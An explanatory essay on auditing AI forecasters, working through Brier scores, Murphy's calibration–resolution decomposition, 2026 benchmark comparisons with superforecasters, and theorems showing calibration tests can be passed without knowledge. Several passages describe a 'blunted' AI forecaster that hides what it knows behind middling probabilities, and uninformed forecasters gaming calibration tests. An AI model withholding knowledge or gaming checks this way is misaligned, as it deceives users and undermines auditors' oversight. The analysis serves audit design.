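# Calibration and resolution in auditing forecasters that humans cannot outpredict

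## What can an auditor check when no human forecasts better?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services have long published such forecasts for rain, and forecasting tournaments collect them for elections, wars and prices. AI systems now compete in these tournaments alongside people, and as of late 2026 the best of them do about as well as the best people. Auditing such a system means finding out from the outside how far its probabilities should be trusted, which is harder now that the auditor can't ask a better forecaster to check them.

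The auditor can still wait and compare the stated probabilities with what happened. Most people who do this look at calibration, such as whether about 70% of the events that a forecaster put at 70% happened. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Much of what an auditor wants to know depends on resolution, which is how well the forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that will not.

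### Forecasts, outcomes and the Brier score

An audit starts with a question set, a list of yes-or-no questions with written rules for what counts as a yes and by what date. For example, in its spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Once the date has passed, the auditor codes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The base rate is the share of questions in the set whose event happened, so if 30 out of 100 events happened, it is 30%.

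The usual way to grade probabilities against outcomes is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything else scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

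The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p. With chance q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with chance 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. Reporting the true probability therefore gives a better expected score than any other report, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If q is 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while reports of 50% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.25. The unsquared distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. If q is again 70%, an honest report has an expected distance of 0.42, but falsely reporting 100% lowers it to 0.30.

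A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report honestly only if the forecaster is trying to lower its expected score. A system that pursues another goal, or was trained to, can report 50% when its information supports 70%. This raises its expected score by 0.04, but an auditor can't detect the difference from a single question, because the honest report would have scored either 0.09 or 0.49.

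### Calibration, resolution and sharpness

If it rained in a city on 90 of the last 300 days, the base rate is 30%. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every morning was perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the days with that forecast. Anyone who had looked up the city's climate once could have made the same forecasts.

A colleague with a weather model gave 10% on 200 of those days and 70% on the other 100. It rained on 20 of the 10% days and on 70 of the 70% days. Her calibration is perfect too, but unlike the constant forecasts, hers would have helped someone decide when to carry an umbrella. Her forecasts had resolution, also called discrimination, because they sorted the days into groups with rates of rain far below or far above the base rate. The constant forecaster put every day in a single group, so the rate of rain in that group was the base rate.

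Sharpness is how far the stated probabilities spread from their average. It depends only on the forecasts, so an auditor can measure it before any outcomes are known. The constant forecaster has no sharpness, and his colleague has a fair amount. Someone who tossed a coin each morning to choose between forecasting certain rain and certain sunshine would be as sharp as possible, but it would rain on about 30% of the days in each group, so his forecasts would have no resolution and terrible calibration.

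A forecaster can also have resolution without calibration. If the colleague had sorted the days the same way but written 40% for the drier group and 60% for the wetter one, her sorting would be just as good but her probabilities would be wrong. An auditor who noticed this could restore calibration by replacing 40% with 10% and 60% with 70%. The Brier score combines calibration and resolution, but a little algebra separates them.

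### How AI forecasters stand against people

The human benchmark in this field is the superforecaster, a person with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments. According to an article by The Economist, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters' resolution, their ability to tell events that would happen from events that would not, was as good 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters' was 60 days ahead.

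Nine months before AI systems caught up, they were still clearly behind superforecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. As late as February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake its Pro Forecasters, a selected group of top human forecasters, by mid-2027.

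In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large about 41% of the time by chance. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also not significantly different from the superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that no AI had won it before and that one man in Texas built the winning bot in what he estimated was less than 150 hours.

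Neither result shows that AI systems forecast better than the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute calls its own figures more consistent with parity than with outperformance. Its superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the newer AI entries faced, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this and adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting and so has an interest in the answer, but the facts about the baseline are undisputed. The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compared such placings to exhibition results.

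Good Judgment also raises the possibility of copying. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and entrants may see the current price or crowd estimate. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. In *The Copier Line*, an unreviewed but documented analysis, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries against the price that ForecastBench supplied. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The 527 entries included the superforecasters' median forecast, so it was not shown to beat the price either.

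FutureEval, Metaculus's series of bot tournaments, is probably the fairest available contest between bots and human forecasters, because ten Pros answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and compared the two teams on 99 questions. The bot team finished 1.25 points behind on a scale where zero means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The gap was 11.3 points in mid-2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

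Metaculus adds that a result like this should not be read as a tie, since 99 questions are too few to establish one. The summer round was even closer. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros led by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935), although individual Pros took the top four places when people and bots competed individually.

The premise that no human forecasts better is limited to questions that resolve within months, where nobody can currently point to a group of people who are reliably more accurate than the best AI systems. People may still lead on other questions. The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times cites Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting startup Mantic, for the view that human judgment keeps an edge on forecasts over several years, but adds that competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough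 for anyone to test this rigorously. Astral Codex Ten reported that researchers thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. The long-range exception is of little use to an auditor because the outcomes are years away.

### What the auditor can and cannot see

An auditor can learn almost nothing from a single forecast. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%, as Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and a bot won. The forecast may have been too low, or it may have been right, since an event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven. The auditor would need to know the true chance to tell which, and only a better forecaster could offer a better estimate of it.

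Asking several forecasters the same question gives an auditor only limited help. Alexander asked two commercial AI systems how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same published evidence and share its errors. If they had disagreed, the auditor would have had no reason to side with the human over AI systems with equal track records.

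Outcomes over many questions do give the auditor evidence, and the auditor can compute a Brier score from them, but the score is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Alexander points out that a perfect hit rate means little if the questions were about whether the sun would rise, and the same is true of a good Brier score. On a set with a base rate of 5%, a forecaster who gives 5% every time scores 0.0475. That looks much better than the constant rain forecaster's 0.21, although both forecasters have zero resolution. ForecastBench has had a similar problem. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The pool of questions used to rescale the index had become harder.

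No one knows how good a score was attainable, either. Honest reporting cannot remove the q(1 − q) term in the formula above, and the size of that term depends on what the forecaster knows. For someone who has seen tomorrow's announcement, q is 0 or 1 and the best possible score is zero. Someone who hasn't seen it may be unable to get below 0.2. The limit is roughly understood for weather, because chaos in the atmosphere makes forecasts worthless beyond about 15 days, but it is not understood for elections and wars. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, argue that trained people already forecast geopolitical events about as well as the randomness of those events allows. If they are right, an AI system that scores at human level has little more information to reveal, but if they are wrong, it could have a good deal more information than its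 forecasts show.

While people forecast better than models, their scores partly showed the auditor how much a model could improve. In October 2025, the superforecasters' better score of 0.081 was evidence that GPT-4.5, at 0.101, was missing something that others could find. Once a model matches the best human forecasters, that evidence disappears, and the auditor can no longer tell how much better a good score could have been.

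### Three forecasters to tell apart

An auditor has to distinguish three kinds of forecaster. A candid, informed forecaster knows something about the questions and reports the probability it believes. For a machine, "believes" means the estimate its processing supports, whether or not it outputs that estimate. An uninformed forecaster knows only the base rate. It may be honest, as the man who gave 30% every morning was. A blunted forecaster knows more than its stated probabilities reveal.

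(A forecaster that claims knowledge it lacks, like the coin-tosser, is a lesser worry here. Its confident forecasts fail too often, and an ordinary calibration check over enough questions will find it out.)

A system's forecasts can be blunted without any intent to deceive. Training may have pushed the system towards cautious middling numbers, or its developer may have added a rule that does so. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that 38% of the prize-winning bots in a survey of the autumn 2025 tournament capped their predictions at a maximum or minimum, probably because one mistake at very high confidence can erase a season's gains. If a cap lowers a forecast from 99.5% to 97%, a user who sees only the 97% can't tell whether the cap hid a little knowledge or corrected overconfidence. But a developer that sold forecasts and also traded on them would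 have a motive to keep the sharper numbers for itself, and a system could withhold what it knows if its training had given it a reason to.

In the city with 90 wet days in 300, the colleague with the weather model could still privately sort the days into 10% and 70% chances of rain but now announce 30% every morning. Her published forecasts would be identical to the constant forecaster's, so her calibration, resolution and Brier score would be too. An auditor could not tell from those 300 forecasts and outcomes which of the two has a weather model.

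## How does the Brier score separate calibration from resolution?

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score can be split into three parts. The first measures calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The second measures resolution, which is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. The third depends only on the questions. An auditor can compute all three from a list of forecasts and outcomes, without knowing how the forecaster made the forecasts.

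### Three forecasters on the same questions

Suppose three forecasters answered the same 1,000 questions. All the questions have resolved, and 300 of the events happened, so the base rate is 30%.

The first forecaster is candid. She gave 90% to 200 questions, and 180 of those events happened. She gave 30% to another 200, and 60 happened. She gave 10% to the remaining 600, and 60 happened. The second forecaster gave 30% to every question. The third sorted the questions into the same three groups as the first, but he is overconfident, so he wrote 100% where she wrote 90% and 0% where she wrote 10%.

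Their Brier scores are 0.114 for the candid forecaster, 0.21 for the constant one and 0.122 for the overconfident one. The overconfident forecaster was certain and wrong on 80 questions, each of which added 1 point to his total. His 200 forecasts of 30% added 0.21 each on average, or 42 points in all, and his other forecasts added nothing. His total was 122 points over 1,000 questions, an average of 0.122.

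The scores rank the three forecasters. An auditor would also want to know that the candid and overconfident forecasters can tell the same questions apart, and that the constant forecaster is as well calibrated as the candid one, but the scores don't show either fact.

### Deriving the three terms

Siegert writes in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that Murphy's proof was long and relied on geometry and repeated quadratic equations. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) give a shorter proof that uses the same trick twice.

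The first step is to group together all the questions to which the forecaster gave the same number. This works as it stands only if the forecaster used each number many times, and real forecasters often don't. The proof needs these symbols:

- N is the number of questions, and K is the number of groups.
- Pₖ is the probability that the forecaster stated for every question in group k.
- nₖ is the number of questions in group k.
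- fₖ is the share of events in group k that happened.
- b is the base rate.
- y is the outcome of a single question, coded 1 or 0.

For a question in group k, the forecast missed the outcome by y − Pₖ. Adding and subtracting the group's event frequency splits this error in two:

y − Pₖ = (y − fₖ) + (fₖ − Pₖ).

Squaring both sides gives

(y − Pₖ)² = (y − fₖ)² + (fₖ − Pₖ)² + 2(y − fₖ)(fₖ − Pₖ).

The last piece, the cross term, adds up to zero over the whole group. The factor fₖ − Pₖ is the same for every question in the group, and the values of y − fₖ add up to zero because fₖ is the average of the outcomes. In the overconfident forecaster's 100% group, for example, fₖ is 0.9. The 180 events that happened contribute 0.1 each, for a total of 18, and the 20 that did not happen contribute −0.9 each, for a total of −18.

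The average squared error in the group is therefore (fₖ − Pₖ)² plus the average of (y − fₖ)². The second quantity is the variance of the outcomes within the group, and it equals fₖ(1 − fₖ). It is small when nearly all the events in the group turned out the same way and largest when half of them happened. Averaging over all the groups, and weighting each by its share of the questions, gives

Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(Pₖ − fₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖ fₖ(1 − fₖ),

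where Σ means a sum over the K groups. This has the same shape as the formula for the expected score of a single forecast, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), with an observed frequency in place of the unknown true chance.

This two-term form of the decomposition is older than Murphy's three-term one. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) call the first term the calibration score and the second the refinement score. Lower is better for both. The candid forecaster's calibration score is 0, because her stated probabilities match the frequencies in all three groups. Her refinement score is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.114, which is her whole Brier score.

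Murphy's form splits the refinement score again. The trick is the same, but this time the starting point is the distance between an outcome and the base rate:

y − b = (y − fₖ) + (fₖ − b).

After squaring and adding up, the cross term vanishes for the same reason as before. The average of (y − b)² over the whole question set is the variance of all the outcomes, b(1 − b), so

b(1 − b) = (1/N) Σ nₖ fₖ(1 − fₖ) + (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − b)².

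The left side is the uncertainty term, UNC. The first term on the right is the refinement score, and the second is resolution, RES. The refinement score is therefore UNC − RES. Writing REL for the calibration score gives Murphy's result:

Brier = REL − RES + UNC.

REL is short for Murphy's term "reliability", but a high REL means that the forecasts are unreliable. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest calling it "miscalibration" instead. Some recent statistical papers replace REL with MCB, for miscalibration, and RES with DSC, for discrimination. Merkle and Hartman also sum the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every term, so their figures are not directly comparable with the ones here.

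All three forecasters have the same UNC, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because they answered the same questions. The candid forecaster's RES is

0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.072 + 0 + 0.024 = 0.096.

Three quarters of this comes from the 200 questions she put at 90%, although they are only a fifth of the set. The score squares each group's distance from the base rate, so a small group of events that the forecaster correctly identified as likely can add more than a much larger group of unlikely ones. Her middle group adds nothing, because its events happened at exactly the base rate.

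### Each term as a difference between two scores

Siegert explains the terms more simply by scoring three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes: the original forecasts, a recalibrated set that replaces each stated probability with the event frequency in its group, and a reference set that gives the base rate for every question. REL is the original score minus the recalibrated score, RES is the reference score minus the recalibrated score, and UNC is the reference score.

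For the overconfident forecaster, recalibration turns 100% back into 90% and 0% back into 10%, which lowers his score from 0.122 to 0.114. His REL is the difference, 0.008. The reference forecast scores 0.21, which is 0.096 worse than his recalibrated forecasts. This second difference is his RES, and it is the same as the candid forecaster's.

REL is therefore the part of the score that an auditor could correct using only a table of past forecasts and outcomes, without knowing anything about the subject of the questions. Such a table would not help the constant forecaster, because the frequency in his only group already matches his forecast of 30%, so recalibration would not change his forecasts.

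The reference forecast has an advantage over a real forecaster because it uses the observed base rate of 30%, which nobody knew beforehand. A forecaster who guessed 25% for every event would have scored 0.2125, with a REL of 0.0025 and no resolution.

### Sorting and labelling

Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two jobs. The forecaster first sorts the questions into groups, then labels each group with a number. The refinement score depends only on the sorting, while the calibration score depends on how closely each number matches how often the events in its group happen.

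The formula for RES contains the size of each group, the frequency of events in it and the base rate, but not its label, Pₖ, so an auditor can change every label without changing RES, as long as different groups keep different labels. Giving two groups the same label merges them, which can lower RES. The labels don't have to be numbers. If the candid forecaster had called her three groups red, green and blue, her RES would still be 0.096, although nobody could have computed her Brier score without first translating the colours into probabilities.

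Foster and Hart also consider a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly, so the refinement score is 0. The calibration score is 0.0625 because the forecasts are too close to 50%. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, but the forecasts show no sign of the pattern, and the refinement score is 0.25.

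RES therefore measures what a forecaster distinguishes, whatever numbers it attaches. A forecaster who is always exactly wrong puts this to an extreme test. On the 1,000 questions, he gives 0% to the 300 events that happen and 100% to the 700 that do not. His Brier score is 1, the worst possible. Yet his two groups are completely pure, since every event in the first happened and none in the second did. His RES is

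0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.

His RES equals UNC, the highest possible value, because the refinement score cannot fall below zero. His REL is 1. Prati and Johari point out that any forecaster who is always exactly wrong gets these values, and that RES does not depend on the direction of the forecasts. Someone who can be wrong every time must be able to tell which events will happen, and a reader who swapped his 0% and 100% would have perfect forecasts.

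An auditor may still prefer not to give credit for reversed forecasts. Prati and Johari describe another version of the decomposition, in which the recalibrated probability cannot fall as the stated probability rises. Under that rule, the always-wrong forecaster is best corrected to 30% on every question, so his RES is 0 and his REL is 0.79. This version suits a user who plans to act on the forecasts roughly as published. Murphy's original version is better for an auditor who wants to know what information a system has, because it gives credit for knowledge even when the stated probabilities misrepresent it.

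### The skill score and its limits

The skill score reduces the influence of the questions on a Brier score by expressing a forecaster's improvement over the base rate as a share of the largest possible improvement:

skill = (UNC − Brier)/UNC = (RES − REL)/UNC.

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who does no better than the base rate has 0. Skill is negative when REL is larger than RES, meaning that errors in the forecaster's labels add more to the Brier score than the sorting takes away. The table gives the terms for the three forecasters, the always-wrong forecaster and the coin-tosser from the rain example, all answering these 1,000 questions. The coin-tosser's two groups hold 500 questions each, and events are assumed to have happened at the base rate in both.

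| Forecaster | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0 | 0.096 | 0.21 | 0.114 | 0.46 |
| Overconfident | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.21 | 0.122 | 0.42 |
| Constant 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.29 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | −1.38 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 | −3.76 |

The always-wrong forecaster gets a far lower skill score than the coin-tosser, although he has all the information and the coin-tosser has none. The scores are fair as a measure of the published forecasts, but they would badly mislead an auditor trying to find out what each forecaster knew.

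On a given set of questions, a Brier score fixes only the difference between RES and REL. If two forecasters have equal scores, as Merkle and Hartman note, neither can be better on both terms. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with a RES of 0.088 would also score 0.122, the same as the overconfident forecaster. Recalibration would improve the overconfident forecaster's score but not the other's, so an auditor should report REL and RES separately.

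Comparing RES between question sets takes more care. RES can never exceed UNC, so a set with a base rate of 5% allows a RES of at most 0.0475. The candid forecaster could not reach 0.096 on that set, however much she knew. Dividing RES by UNC puts the sets on the same scale but does not make them equally hard, because events with the same base rate can be easy to predict in one set and nearly random in another.

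The wording of the questions also affects the terms. Merkle and Hartman discuss this in the context of a forecasting tournament run for the American intelligence agencies, with questions ranging from elections to disease counts. In rain forecasting the event is defined the same way every day, but in a mixed set the choice of which outcome counts as the event is often arbitrary. For example, a question can ask whether a minister will resign by June or whether she will stay in office until then.

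Suppose the candid forecaster's 600 unlikely questions had been worded the other way round. She would have given them 90% instead of 10%, and 540 of the events would have happened instead of 60. Her Brier score would still be 0.114, but the base rate would rise from 30% to 78%, UNC would fall from 0.21 to 0.1716, and RES would fall from 0.096 to 0.0576. Her skill would drop from 0.46 to 0.34, even though she knew the same things and made equivalent forecasts.

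Merkle and Hartman's remedy is to compute the terms under many different codings of the outcomes and average the results. A simpler precaution is to compare forecasters only on the same questions with the same wording. The base rate then cannot cause differences in RES, though the size of those differences still depends on the wording.

### Other proper scoring rules

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every proper scoring rule splits into the same three terms, whether or not it uses squared errors. He credits the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg with a similar 1982 result for yes-or-no questions and extends it to questions with any finite number of answers.

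His proof uses two quantities that are defined for every such score. The entropy of a probability q is the expected score of a forecaster who correctly reports q. The divergence between p and q is the extra expected loss from reporting p when the true probability is q. For the Brier score, the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (p − q)². In the general decomposition, UNC is the entropy of the base rate, REL is the average divergence between the stated probabilities and the event frequencies, and RES is the average divergence between the base rate and those frequencies.

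The logarithmic score is the other common case. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, so lower is again better. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.105 in natural logarithms, and one who gave it 10% scores 2.303. The entropy of q is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), and the divergence is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

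which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

On the 1,000 questions, UNC under the log score is 0.611. The candid forecaster has a REL of 0 and a RES of 0.229, so her score is 0.382. The overconfident forecaster again has the same RES, because he sorted the questions the same way, but his REL is infinite. He gave zero probability to 80 outcomes that occurred, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Under the Brier score, the same mistakes added only 0.008 to his score.

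Even if he had stopped at 99% and 1%, his REL would be 0.116 under the log score, about half of his RES, and 0.0065 under the Brier score, about 7% of his RES. Both scores reflect the same ability to distinguish cases, but his overconfidence matters much more under the log score. An auditor who worries about rare, confident errors therefore has reason to compute both.

Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, study a broad family of losses for predicting averages, which includes squared error. They show that the miscalibration and discrimination terms can always be written using only the predictions, the average outcome for each prediction and the overall average outcome. They also warn that different losses in the family can rank the same predictors differently. Two auditors who choose different proper scores may therefore disagree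 about which of two forecasters has more resolution, even if neither has made a mistake.

Siegert's method of subtracting one score from another also works for any scoring rule, and it lets the auditor replace the base rate with a stronger reference forecast. He tried this on forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score for quantities instead of yes-or-no events. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when measured against the historical distribution of temperatures, and 0.043 degrees when measured against a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature. The miscalibration term was the same in both cases because it does not involve the reference forecast.

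Bröcker calls one forecaster sufficient for another if she could imitate him statistically by taking her own forecasts and, where necessary, adding random noise. The candid forecaster is sufficient for the constant one, since she could imitate him by writing 30% every time, but he cannot imitate her. Bröcker shows that, under every proper scoring rule, a sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution as the one she can imitate. Many pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked this way. If one knows about elections and the other about epidemics, neither may be able to imitate the other, and then which of them has more resolution can depend on the choice of score.

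## Why can a forecaster that knows nothing pass a calibration test?

A forecaster passes a calibration test if the miscalibration term, REL, is close enough to zero, whatever the resolution. A forecaster who can't tell one question from another can therefore pass by giving every question the same probability, if it matches how often the events happen overall. That probability is often easy to find, and when it isn't, the forecaster can still pass by choosing forecasts partly at random.

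### When the base rate is enough

In Foster and Hart's example, it rains on alternate days. A forecaster who knows only that half the days are wet can say 50% every day and be as well calibrated as one who gets every day exactly right, although his Brier score is 0.25 and the other's is 0. After an odd number of days he is slightly off, because there has been one more wet day than dry, but after nine days his REL has already fallen to 0.003.

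In practice a forecaster has to estimate the base rate, but the estimate can be rough. Suppose each event in a set of 300 independently has a 30% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 30% every time has an expected REL of 0.0007, which comes entirely from luck in the outcomes. If he instead estimated the rate from 100 similar past cases, he would typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points, and his expected REL would rise to 0.0028. Few auditors would notice so small an REL in a Brier score of about 0.21.

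The method fails if the base rate shifts. Suppose 100 dry days are followed by 100 wet ones, and each day the forecaster gives the share of wet days so far as the chance of rain. He says 0% throughout the dry spell, 33% on day 150 and just under 50% on day 200. Every forecast in the second half is below 50%, yet it rains every day. He would have been calibrated over the whole period if he had said 50% every day, but to choose that number he would have had to know in advance that half the days would be wet.

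### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the base rate or anything else about the events. They treat forecasting as a game in which the forecaster picks a method and an opponent, Nature, picks the sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who uses a deterministic rule will always be badly calibrated on some sequence, but one who can randomise can bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence.

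Later work often gives Nature more power. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe a version in which Nature can adapt to the forecaster and sees everything he does except his random draws, but the forecaster still wins. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that the guarantee holds even when an opponent chooses the events, so it also covers outcomes that people change in response to a forecast.

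The argument that the forecaster must randomise goes back to Dawid in 1982 and Oakes in 1985. Suppose the forecaster follows a fixed rule that Nature knows. Nature makes it rain whenever the rule gives a probability below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Each stated probability is then at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on the days it was given, so REL is at least 0.25 however long the game lasts.

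A little randomness defeats this strategy. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, Nature has to choose the weather before seeing how the coin lands. It can no longer make rain follow only the lower number, so over many days it will rain about equally often after both. If that frequency is far from 50%, the forecaster can move both numbers towards it.

Nature's strategy against the fixed rule also depends on a sharp distinction between forecasts just below 50% and those just above it. Foster and Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) shows that a forecaster can meet a weaker standard without randomising. Under this standard, called "continuous" calibration, nearby forecasts count as nearly the same.

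### How the forecaster can guarantee calibration

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) presents one proof, which uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. If Nature had to reveal its strategy, including any odds it used, before the forecaster chose his, he could work out the chance of rain each day and state it, rounded to the nearest percentage point. He would then be calibrated in the long run. The minimax theorem applies to games with a finite number of strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a player who may randomise can guarantee as good an expected result by choosing first as by choosing second. The forecaster therefore has a randomised method that works even if he doesn't know Nature's strategy, though the proof doesn't show what that method is.

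Foster and Hart's forecast-hedging argument leads to an explicit method. In a simple version, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a record for each number. For a number P that he has stated n times, let f be the frequency of rain on those days and let e = f − P be the error so far. The group contributes ne² to the total from which REL is computed. If he states P again and the outcome is y, coded 1 for rain and 0 for dry, let z = y − P. The group's contribution changes by

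2ez − e² + (z − e)²/(n + 1).

The last term shrinks as the group grows, so in the long run only the first two matter.

If one of his numbers has no error so far, or he has never used it, he states that number. Otherwise, it must have rained too often on the days he said 0% and too rarely on the days he said 100%. So there must be two neighbouring numbers where it rained too often on the days he said the lower one and too rarely on the days he said the higher one. He picks one of these two at random, with a higher chance of picking the one with the smaller error.

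Suppose it has rained on 40% of the days he called 30%, an error of 0.10, and on 35% of the days he called 40%, an error of −0.05. He now says 30% with a chance of one third and 40% with a chance of two thirds. The average value of ez is then

- if it rains: ⅓ × 0.10 × 0.7 + ⅔ × (−0.05) × 0.6 = 0.0033
- if it stays dry: ⅓ × 0.10 × (−0.3) + ⅔ × (−0.05) × (−0.4) = 0.0033

The two results are the same, so the forecaster doesn't need to know whether it will rain. Rain would make the lower number's record worse and the higher number's better, and a dry day would do the opposite. He has chosen the odds so that these effects cancel on average. The remainder comes from the 10-point gap between the two numbers. After subtracting the average of e², the first two terms add 0.0017 in this example, and they can never add more than a quarter of the squared gap, which is 0.0025. His expected REL is therefore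 no higher than 0.0025 in the long run. If he used every whole percentage instead, the limit would be 0.000025.

Hedging doesn't give the forecaster any resolution. Foster and Hart point out that on a sequence of fair coin tosses, every forecaster's refinement score stays close to 0.25, so no method can guarantee a low Brier score the way hedging guarantees a low REL. The hedging method also makes no use of patterns when they exist. In Foster and Hart's example, rain usually lasts exactly two days. After a dry day and then a wet one, the next day is wet 90% of the time, and after two wet days it is dry 90% of the time. A forecaster who noticed this could sort those days into groups with a within-group variance of only 0.09, but he would have to set that knowledge aside to run the calibration procedure instead.

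### What a finite audit changes

The theorem concerns the long run, but an audit might cover only a few hundred questions. According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), the early results covered only infinite sequences, and finite versions came later, from Sandroni and from Vovk and Shafer. For the hedging method above, the terms that shrink add up to a ceiling on expected REL of about 0.063 after 1,000 questions and 0.011 after 10,000. After 100 questions, the ceiling is too high to be useful.

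These figures are deliberately crude and assume the worst possible sequence, so the method will usually do better. But a constant forecaster whose guess at the base rate was off by 25 points would also get a REL of 0.063. In an audit of 1,000 questions, a rough guess at the base rate is therefore as good a way to pass as the worst-case guarantee, and much simpler. Gupta and Ramdas show that, for the measure of calibration error they study, randomised methods can make the error shrink as one over the square root of the number of forecasts, and that no method can do better in general. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many questions.

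The hedging method also requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. That works for daily rain, but in a tournament with hundreds of open questions, a forecaster may have to answer most of them before any has resolved, and would then have to rely on a guess at the base rate.

A short record doesn't help the auditor, however. Even a candid and fully informed forecaster will be somewhat miscalibrated by chance, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance, and more of it when there are fewer questions. The same tolerance makes it easier for an uninformed forecaster to pass.

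More data may not solve this problem. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) studies a case that should be easy for the auditor, where the expert may only propose theories in which the order of the outcomes carries no information. The auditor can separate informed experts from uninformed ones if the record is infinite, but not if it is finite, even though a long enough finite record lets him estimate the underlying frequency as accurately as he likes.

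### Other tests have the same weakness

A series of results beginning with Sandroni's in 2003 shows that most cleverer tests would also fail to catch a forecaster who passes on calibration alone. To set out what these results cover, *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) considers tests that a truthful expert will very probably pass, whatever the true probabilities are. The calibration test is one of these, because someone who reports the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated (Dawid, 1982). Olszewski and Sandroni call a test manipulable if an expert who knows nothing can randomize his choice of theory so that he will very probably pass, whatever happens.

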